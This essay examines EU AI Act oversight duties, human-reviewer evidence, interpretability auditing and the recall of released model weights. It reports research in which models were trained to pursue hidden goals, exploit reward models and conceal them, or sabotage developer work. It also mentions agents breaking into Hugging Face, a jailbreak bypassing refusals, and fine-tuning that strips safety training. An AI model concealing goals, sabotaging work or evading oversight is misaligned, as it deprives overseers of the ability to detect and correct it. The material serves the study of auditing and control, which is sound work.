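When OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, only company policy governed who could have stopped it and when. The EU's AI Act will soon limit companies' discretion over that decision for "high-risk" AI systems, through two duties that do not yet apply. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee such a system while it is in use and to interrupt it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to suspend it if they have reason to think it dangerous.

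### What the two articles require

The high-risk category has two parts. One covers stand-alone systems in sensitive fields, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples. The other covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose rather than its capability. A simple program that ranks job applicants is a standard example, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face would probably have fallen outside the category.

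Article 14 is addressed mainly to the *provider*, the company that puts the system on the market. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it are able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it
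- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or both. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must also separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

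The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out separate duties for the customer, or *deployer*. The deployer must monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must tell the provider and the market surveillance authority, and suspend use. This duty to suspend use, in Article 26(5), goes further than Article 14, which requires only that people *can* stop the system.

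### Later dates and exempt systems

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems. A few days before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The legislators explained that the technical standards, official guidance and national authorities were all late.

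Systems already on the market before those dates stay exempt unless their designs later change significantly, and a provider that has lawfully sold one unit by then can keep selling the same model unchanged. An employer could buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without either duty applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs don't change. The exemption also gives providers a reason to leave old designs alone, since adding a better way to stop a system could count as a significant change.

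The Omnibus also removed industrial machinery, where stop buttons are most familiar, from the Act's direct scope. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery law, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

### What the text leaves open

The two articles set out a means of stopping and a duty to stop, but they answer few of the questions that caused trouble in the June and July incidents.

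| Question | What the articles provide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Who may stop the system? | People to whom the deployer assigns oversight, with the necessary authority | Whether they may act alone or need a manager's approval |
| On what evidence? | The deployer must suspend use when it has "reason to consider" that there may be a risk | How strong the reason must be, and whose judgment counts |
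| Within what time? | The deployer must notify others "without undue delay" | Any time limit for the stop itself |
| What is a safe state? | The system must come to a halt in one | What that state is for a given system |
| When may it restart? | Nothing | Who decides, and on what evidence |

The safe state is easy to define for a machine that does no harm when it stands still, but harder to define for software that ranks emergency calls by urgency. Calls keep coming after a dispatcher halts the software, so the state is safe only if enough people are on duty to rank them by hand, which a provider can't guarantee by installing a stop button.

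Perez also asks how to deal with a system that evades the stop and who is accountable if nobody acts in time. Both questions matter particularly for AI agents. Other countries' rules are no more complete. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

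Some of this vagueness is reasonable, because one article has to cover both a hiring tool and a medical device, and no single time limit would suit both. Article 14 requires measures that match a system's risks, autonomy and context, and leaves the detail to technical standards. A provider that follows a recognised standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act, so the standard may matter more in practice than the article.

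The relevant standard, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is still a draft. The German standards institute published it in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. Its headings rightly include the time available for a reaction, cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, overload, testing for automation bias, and the transition to a safe state. The European Commission's guidance is also incomplete. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) deal only with which systems are high-risk and leave advice on meeting the requirements to later documents.

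### Control and oversight

The Act uses "oversight" for several different activities. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates two of them. *Control* acts before or during operation to prevent a failure, for example through a fixed limit on what a system may do or a person who must approve each action. *Oversight* works through policy and governance, or through review after the event, to detect failures, repair them or give people reasons to avoid the next one.

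An anomaly detector that alerts a person is a form of oversight, but it prevents harm only if the person then has some means of control. In the intervention chain, oversight may supply the detection and the decision, and control carries out the stop.

Either approach could satisfy Article 14 on paper. For example, two employers might use the same program to reject unsuitable job applicants. The first relies on control. A recruiter must approve every rejection before it goes out, and can override the program or switch it off. The second relies on oversight. An auditor reviews a sample of rejections each month and can reverse them, and a written procedure allows a manager to suspend the program. Both employers can point to trained people, a way to reverse outputs and a way to stop the system. The draft standard lists retrospective review as one category of oversight measure, alongside continuous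 monitoring and intervention after an alert.

Yet both arrangements could fail completely. If the first employer's recruiter has 400 rejections to approve each day, spending 30 seconds on each would take three hours and twenty minutes. A recruiter with other work to do may start approving them unread, and so miss errors that could still be corrected before the intervention deadline. The second employer's auditor may read every sampled case carefully, but if the company fills its vacancies within two weeks, the auditor will find many of the wrongful rejections after the deadline, when the applicants have already lost the job.

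Manheim and Homewood identify systems in which people can't realistically intervene in real time. Some, such as the controller of a car's fuel injection, act too fast. Others produce results that people can't assess quickly enough, such as AI-written changes to complicated software. An arrangement that once worked can also fail when a system is used differently. A self-driving car that pulls over and waits for instructions relies on somebody noticing, and nobody may notice if the car is making a delivery with no one inside.

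They conclude that a developer or deployer has to argue, for each risk, that its supervision is sufficient. The argument should state the conditions under which a method works, how it can fail and when somebody will review it. Saying that a human is in the loop establishes none of this. Article 14 does require that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", and a strict regulator could use that word to demand such an argument, while a lenient one could accept a job description and a training certificate.

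### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such rules can do harm. Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what these policies expect of them, which is to recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green adds that the policies nevertheless make it acceptable to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because a person appears to be in charge. Officials and vendors gain a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong they can blame the person who failed to intervene.

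The second step doesn't follow automatically from the first. A useless safeguard does harm only if it changes what people do, for instance by persuading an agency to buy a system it would otherwise have rejected. Some agencies might have bought the system even without a human reviewer. In those cases the reviewer would add little protection but wouldn't cause the harm.

The AI Act partly avoids Green's objection. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't remove a system's high-risk status. A provider therefore can't avoid the Act's other requirements by adding a human reviewer, though it might avoid those of a rule that covers only fully automated decisions. Article 14 treats human oversight as protection against risks that remain after those other requirements are met.

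Green instead proposes a more demanding process. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and produce empirical evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would then be able to review and approve that justification. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires evidence that overseers catch errors. Article 14 mentions automation bias only to require that overseers be able to stay aware of it, but people can know about a bias and still have it.

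### Whether people intervene

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one of the largest direct tests, which Anthropic ran on users of Claude Code, its coding agent. The agent normally asked for permission before running a command that could change something. In the study, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, but approving it would not run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

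They refused the command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automated check, in which a second AI model reviews each action. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
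| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The second column matters most for a law that relies on people as a further layer of protection. Of the 116 commands that the automated check let through, the testers caught six, or about 5 percent. They would have caught about 16 if their successes had been independent of the check's. Adding a human reviewer after this check would have raised the total share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

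The results call for caution because Anthropic used them to justify replacing its permission requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, and people may take more care with files they value. But the command was clearly dangerous and the program had paused for permission, which made the task easier than many that Article 14 would assign to an overseer.

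People have more reason to think about each case in medical experiments, but the effect is still large. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct category in about 80 percent of cases when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82 to about 46 percent.

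In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 physicians in Pakistan into two groups to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Both groups could consult advice from ChatGPT, but one group's advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. That group scored 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 85 percent for the group with unaltered advice. Because no group worked without AI, the study cannot separate the harm of misleading advice from the loss of good advice, but a hospital relying on a system that is sometimes wrong would face both problems.

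Unlike the people in these experiments, drivers taking over from an automated car have very little time to think. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, combined 129 studies and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. At 108 kilometres per hour, a car travels 82 metres in that time. The average in each experiment ranged from under one second to almost 20 seconds, and drivers' times varied more in experiments with longer averages.

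A designer therefore can't treat 2.7 seconds as the time drivers need, because many would respond too late if a system gave them exactly that much warning. The usual measure also covers only the time until the driver first responds, not the time until the car is safely under control. Vehicle engineers already classify hazards by how likely drivers are to avert them, but Article 14 contains no comparable scale.

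### Approvals in everyday use

Outside experiments, most users of Claude Code approve almost every permission request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of requests, and by August 2026 the company's figure was 97 percent. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless. But approval rates can't distinguish that reviewer from one who approves nearly everything unread, so experiments with commands known to be dangerous are more informative.

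Many users also stop the program from asking for permission. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. About 62 percent of users had at least once switched them off or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, the text instructions that can change or delete almost anything on a computer. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, citing a separate Anthropic study, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without permission requests roughly 20 percent of the time, compared with over 40 percent for people with 750 sessions.

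This is partly a move from control to oversight, in Manheim and Homewood's terms. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* notes that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, describing the same study, says these users don't intervene much more often. Watching and interrupting may be a sensible way to supervise a long task whose errors are easy to undo, but it is little use against a command that deletes a database in a second.

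Coding assistance isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 wouldn't normally apply to Claude Code. But its permission requests offer very favourable conditions for the kind of human oversight the article describes, because the agent waits, the person has the authority to refuse, and refusing takes one keypress. People still mostly approve the requests or arrange not to see them.

### How much better people can do

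Defenders of human oversight can reply that these results come from badly designed tasks. A person who has to answer the same question a hundred times a day shouldn't be expected to judge well. People might do much better with better training, less work and clearer information, and some of the evidence supports this.

Anthropic's testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. The automated check showed no such drop. Shorter sessions would help, but they can't solve the problem alone, because even fresh reviewers would let through about 83 of every 100 dangerous commands.

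The form of the question seems to matter too. When Claude Code presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected it 39 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for single permission requests. This shows that the same users will disagree with the agent when the question is less frequent and concerns something they care about. It doesn't show that they were 13 times better at spotting danger, since people often reject a harmless plan because they want something else. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded faster to a warning by sound or vibration than to a purely visual one. Drivers who were holding a device or looking at something else took longer.

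Evidence on training is mixed. Drivers responded faster to a take-over if they had already experienced one in the same experiment. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but they were still wrong more than half the time, and such experience takes years to gain. The physicians were still misled by bad advice after 20 hours of training. The training may have helped somewhat, but the study had no untrained group for comparison.

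The Act requires a second opinion for biometric identification, but this helps less than one might expect. If two reviewers each caught 13.6 percent of errors independently, together they would catch about 25 percent. The real figure could be lower, because people with similar training tend to miss the same things and each reviewer may rely on the other.

Software could also make the routine checks first, as when a model sorts a monitor's alarms before people see them. In an earlier test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the automated check blocked 0.4 percent of harmless ones. A developer whose agent takes 500 such actions a day would face about two mistaken blocks instead of 500 requests, and would have time to think about both. But people would no longer review the commands that the check wrongly allows. That would have made little difference in the experiment, where people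 caught only six of those commands, but it could matter a lot where reviewers are careful.

The check also performs worse on some cases than on others. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Given the experiment's results, this advice makes sense only if those people examine the changes more carefully than the testers did. An organisation can check whether its own staff do so by repeating the experiment. A hospital, for example, could add known errors to a diagnostic system's recommendations in a training exercise, count how many its staff catch and measure how long they take. This is the kind of evidence that Green wants agencies to produce before they adopt a system, and the hospital could use it to decide whether to redesign the task or do without the system.

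## Auditing a model by looking inside it

A developer can read every weight in its own model and record every activation, the value that each internal unit takes while the model processes text, so it seems that the developer could find a hidden goal before releasing the model. Researchers have tested this by planting a goal in a model, asking auditors who don't know what it is to investigate, and counting how often the auditors find it.

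Complete access to the numbers inside a model gives at most theoretical controllability. In practice, whether anyone could do something about a hidden goal depends on how well people can interpret those numbers.

### What the tools produce

In ordinary software, a programmer wrote each instruction for a purpose, so another programmer can read the code and work out what it does. A language model's weights come from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well but produces no record of what any of them are for. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compares this process to growing a plant, because people set the conditions but can't predict or easily explain the exact structure that results.

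Single neurons, the network's basic units, are the obvious place to start, but many of them respond to unrelated things. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* recalls the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation has been *superposition*, the idea that a model has more concepts than neurons, so unrelated concepts end up sharing neurons.

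A *sparse autoencoder* is a second model that researchers train to undo this mixing. It rewrites the activations *a* at some point in the original model as a sum,

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where each *d* is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature, and each *f* is the strength of that pattern in the current text. The sum may draw on millions of features, but nearly all the strengths are zero for any one text. Researchers label a feature by looking at the passages in which it is strong. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts, in which case 30 million would be about 3 percent of them.

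An *attribution graph* shows how features combine to produce a particular word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

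They needed that experiment because the graph describes a more readable substitute for the model, and the substitute matches the original imperfectly. The graph is also better at explaining what a model did than what it failed to do. When a jailbreak led Haiku to begin giving dangerous instructions, the graph showed how the model produced the words, but not why its refusal mechanism had stayed inactive.

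### A goal planted on purpose

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known test of auditors in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude to please *reward models*, the auxiliary models that score a language model's answers during training, by exploiting their supposed biases. Lindsey and colleagues, who later studied the same model, describe how the goal got there:

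1. The training data included documents about a fictional study, which listed biases that reward models were supposed to have. One was a liking for chocolate in recipes, and another was a liking for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself.
2. Further training rewarded the model for acting on some of these biases, such as the one about chocolate, but never on others, such as the one about poems.
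3. Training also penalised the model for mentioning the biases, so it kept its motive secret when asked.

The model began to act on the biases from the second group too. It had evidently learned a general strategy for getting high scores from reward models, not just a set of specific behaviors.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the hidden objective. Amodei adds that some teams used interpretability tools productively. But four attempts are too few to establish which tools led to success, and nobody can repeat the exercise after learning the answer.

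An AI agent can play the auditing game repeatedly, because each run starts without any memory of the last. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, July 2025) reported that interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to an agent's success in the game.

Access to the training data was unusually valuable here because the data described the goal's components in writing. A goal that arose by accident during training might have no such description. The interpretability results also depended partly on those documents. Lindsey and colleagues recognised a feature that represented the reward models' biases because, in ordinary text, it was active almost only in passages about the fictional study. They had trained their feature-finding model on data that included those passages.

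Looking inside the model did reveal something that a search of the data could not. The feature was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried, whatever the subject, but in only one of the same 100 questions without the conversational format. It also affected the model's behavior, since suppressing it and related features cut the probability that the model would start adding an unrequested verse to a poem from about 48 percent to 12 percent.

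The best argument for inspecting a model's internals is that a goal that rarely affects behaviour may still leave a trace there in every conversation, so auditors don't have to guess which situation would bring it out. However, Lindsey and colleagues already knew the goal when they looked for it. Auditors who didn't would have had to notice the feature they found among 10 million others and realise what it meant.

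### What tracing costs

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When the method worked, the overall picture was usually clear within one to two hours, and checking it by experiment could take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reported that the work takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words.

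Analyzing 1,000 prompts at three hours each takes 3,000 hours, over a year and a half of one person's work. If a quarter of the prompts yield an explanation, each of those 250 explanations takes 12 hours on average. A large company could do this in a week and a half with 50 trained analysts.

But 1,000 short prompts cover very little of what a model does. Each graph explains a single word or part of a word, and an agent may write 10,000 words during one task. Tracing all of them would take one person 30,000 hours, or more than 16 years of work. Analysts would have to choose which words to trace, and to choose well they would need some idea of where the hidden goal affects the output.

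Random sampling doesn't solve this. Suppose a goal comes into play on one prompt in 10,000. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 prompts contains at least one such case is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 percent.

If the graph is informative only a quarter of the time, the chance of usefully explaining such a case falls to about 2.5 percent. A feature that is active in every conversation would avoid the problem, because auditors could use any prompt to look for it. It is unknown how many hidden goals leave such a constant trace, and one planted example is not enough to tell.

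### Handing the audit to other models

Human labour has become less of a constraint since those estimates, because AI agents can now do much of the investigating. Anthropic's agent of July 2025 solved the auditing game in 13 percent of its runs. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 percent. That is roughly the 43 percent chance that at least one of four independent runs would succeed. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so it could perform worse on an unfamiliar model.

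AuditBench tests auditing on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The behaviours included flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and faking solutions to programming problems. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on documents that described it or on example conversations that showed it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, which made 56 models in all. Before that training, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51 percent of test prompts. The stronger method cut that to about 2 percent.

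An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could always talk to the model normally, and most sets included one additional tool.

| Additional tool | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Summaries of tests by another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
| A helper writes many openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
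| A helper has the model write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| A helper has the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Tools that read or change activations helped with the easiest models to audit, which were trained on documents and then only mildly against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. With models trained more strongly against confession, these tools did slightly worse than conversation alone. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger training. The average success rate on them was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat conversation alone by more than about two percentage points.

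In some cases, looking inside the model clearly helped. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. In the version that was easiest to audit, the agent found this scepticism in one of 16 runs by conversation alone and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed towards AI governance. But with each of two tools that work from outside the model, the agent succeeded in 15 runs.

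A tool can also supply the right evidence without leading the agent to the right conclusion. For the models that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested whether the models faked solutions. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check a hypothesis but hard to pick the right one from a huge number of possibilities.

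Their success rates could be too low or too high as estimates for a real audit. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5, with a larger budget, would probably do better. But the agent was told that each model had a planted behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find and has to work out which suspicion is correct. Because every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, the results also don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless one.

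Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless models that had no such training. Petri, the automated auditor, ran about 2,100 test conversations, and then a researcher who does this job in real audits reviewed the results. The researcher sorted all five models correctly within the two hours allowed.

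Petri's summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but that evidence got lost when Petri combined thousands of notes into one report. The human succeeded by reading the conversations with the worst scores. None of the three saboteurs had been trained to hide, so the test shows that the audit can catch a model that makes no effort to avoid it. The audit also relied on the models' behaviour, not their internals.

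### Neurons that are easier to read

Most tools for looking inside a model rely on learned features because researchers believed that individual neurons mixed too many concepts to be interpretable. Several groups challenged this belief in 2026. Early that year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) showed that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, so researchers can trace a model's computation directly through its neurons.

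In October Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, offered the bolder working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata re-examined the image model that had persuaded much of the field that most neurons could not be understood. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata therefore blames the original confusion on design faults and weak tools, not superposition.

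*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of language models, found that neurons are sparse, that their activity is predictable and that short descriptions can capture what they do. The blogger testingthewaters, in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), thinks at least some of this work should carry over to the leading companies' models, but notes that outsiders can't check because the companies keep their designs secret.

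Anthropic's researchers reached a similar conclusion by looking at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to say "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

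Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on safety tasks. They compared each neuron in a modified model with the same neuron in the original, and the differences helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for that task.

If these findings hold for the largest models, auditors can study the model itself instead of an imperfect substitute, and won't need to train a separate feature-finder for each new model. This would remove one of the main obstacles, but others remain. An auditor with a list of readable neurons still has to work out which of them together amount to a goal, and in AuditBench the agent often failed at that step. Comparing two versions of a model reveals only what changed between them, so a goal already present in the earlier version would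 not stand out.

### Amodei's hope and Nanda's doubt

Amodei's essay, from April 2025, is the best-known statement of what interpretability might achieve. In it, he envisions an "MRI for AI", a scan that would very probably reveal deception, power-seeking and other faults. He argues that behaviour is poor evidence of whether a model is deceptive, because a deceptive model would try to behave well, just as a terrorist would deny being one. Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, and Amodei was willing to bet strongly that the full scan would exist within five to ten years.

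The same essay warns that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Amodei could therefore win the bet even if the scan arrived years after the systems that most need it. The essay acknowledges this danger and proposes more research and tighter export controls on chips to gain time.

Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind studies the internals of models, used to share the hope. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious version of it "probably dead" and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. Nanda agrees that a model can fake good behaviour, but he argues that interpretability can't meet the standard that behavioural tests fail. Every current method leaves part of the model unexplained, and the mechanism for deception might be in that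 part. Nobody knows whether an auditor would need to understand 99 percent or 99.99 percent of a model to rule this out.

AuditBench gives Nanda some support. Tools that read activations lost their advantage over conversation when the model was trained not to confess. If internals were much harder to disguise than behaviour, that training should have left the tools largely unaffected. But the agent often used its tools badly, so the evidence may still have been there for a better auditor to find.

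Nanda doesn't conclude that the work is useless. An unreliable method still adds protection if it catches problems that other methods miss. AuditBench shows this with two methods that both work from outside the model. With Petri's summaries, the agent identified models that deferred too readily to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using conversation alone. For models with a hidden concern for animal welfare, conversation alone did better, with 60 successes to 37.

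The case for looking inside a model has grown stronger because behavioural methods are becoming less effective as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the testing report published with the model. Anthropic found the model much more capable than earlier Claude models of solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Auditors therefore need information about a model's internals more than before, but that information has not become more reliable as a result.

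In practice, the two companies' teams have moved in the same direction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described giving up the pursuit of complete understanding for work that researchers can test on today's models. Lindsey reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's team had also shifted substantially, towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities now include watching for misalignment that a model doesn't express in words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Explaining a known incident is easier than searching for an unknown goal, because investigators already know which action to explain, but they can only start after the action has happened.

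### What a clean audit supports

An audit that finds a hidden goal, and confirms it by experiment, gives a developer strong evidence that something is wrong. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence that all is well. Let *p* be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a hidden goal, and let *s* be the probability that the audit would find such a goal. If the audit never accuses a harmless model, the probability that a model has a hidden goal after a clean audit is

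p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

Suppose that *p* is 10 percent, an invented figure. The table shows what remains of it at the success rates reported above.

| Success rate on planted goals | Where it comes from | Probability of a hidden goal after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | Anthropic's 2025 agent, single run | 8.8% |
| 22% | AuditBench, hardest models, average over tools | 8.0% |
| 42% | Anthropic's 2025 agent, pooled runs | 6.1% |
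| 58% | AuditBench, best tool | 4.5% |
| 75% | Three of four human teams | 2.7% |

An audit would have to find about 91 percent of hidden goals to bring the probability down to 1 percent. Lindsey and colleagues similarly wrote in 2025 that if their own method found no problems, this would justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous. Several audits would help more than one, provided they didn't all miss the same goals.

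Even these figures apply to real goals only if auditors find them as often as planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find, because narrow training changes a small and readable part of the model. Real goals might instead be easier to find if training had not taught the model to conceal them. Developers can't directly measure how often their audits find real hidden goals, because they don't know how many the audits missed.

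The audit also has to finish in time. If a company assigned 20 analysts to trace circuits by hand for ten working days before a release, they would have 1,600 hours in total, enough for about 530 short prompts and perhaps 130 explanations. Automated audits are far quicker. In the study by Treutlein and colleagues, a researcher audited five models in no more than two hours, an average of at most 24 minutes each, although the sabotage was overt and the automated tests had already run.

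For some harms, the intervention deadline comes before release. The saboteurs in that test represent a model that damages its developer's own work, which it could do as soon as staff start using it internally. Most of the activity in the Hugging Face incident came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so an audit scheduled for release would never have happened. To cover such cases, a developer has to audit a model before giving it tools and access to internal systems, and repeat the audit as training changes the model.

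Somebody must then act on the result. The researcher in Anthropic's test identified the saboteurs with more than 97 percent confidence and wrote of them, "Would try hard to block broad deployment." It is unclear from this wording whether an auditor could block a release or only argue against it. The decision is harder for the harmless models. The researcher thought it less than 50 percent likely that they were saboteurs, but had seen some warning signs that a real audit would follow up. A developer that hasn't decided in advance whether a release must wait for that follow-up will have to decide as the launch date approaches.

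## Recalling what has been released: model weights and vehicle software

People often assume that a developer who finds a fault in a released model could recall it, as carmakers recall cars. "Recall" covers three remedies. A company can *retrieve* a product, by getting every copy back or making it unusable; *end supply*, so that nobody new obtains it; or *repair* the copies people already have. A food company that recalls contaminated baby formula ends supply and tries to retrieve the tins. In a car recall, the carmaker usually repairs the car and the owner keeps it.

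The distinction hardly matters for a hosted model. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, it ended supply and use together, because no customer had a copy. Once a product is out of its maker's possession, a promise to recall it means little unless the maker specifies which of the three it can do.

### Why nobody can call back downloaded weights

The weights of an open-weight model are files full of numbers. To run the model, a user loads them into a freely available program that does the arithmetic. This requires no contact with the developer, so a downloaded copy keeps working even if the developer deletes the original, changes the licence or goes bankrupt.

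If a developer supplies the weights with a program that asks for permission each time it starts, whoever holds the files can remove that check or load the weights into another program. Training the model to stop on a signal wouldn't be dependable either, since users can train it further. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. Researchers have also used as few as ten unrelated examples to defeat leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge.

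The earlier steps of the intervention chain also fail. A developer can't see who is running its model or for what purpose, so it may never learn of misuse. Tse and colleagues describe partial substitutes, such as watermarks in a model's output and fingerprints that link a modified version to its source. These are hard to preserve once users can alter the weights, and even a successful trace only identifies the model and doesn't locate the other copies.

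In theory, people could still retrieve a released model by finding and erasing every copy. If 400 strangers each hold a copy, and each attempt to erase one has an independent 99 percent chance of success, the chance of erasing them all is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 1.8 percent. One remaining copy is enough to replace the rest, so the intervention deadline for retrieval passes at about the time the first outsider who means to keep a copy finishes downloading it.

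### Two attempts to remove a model

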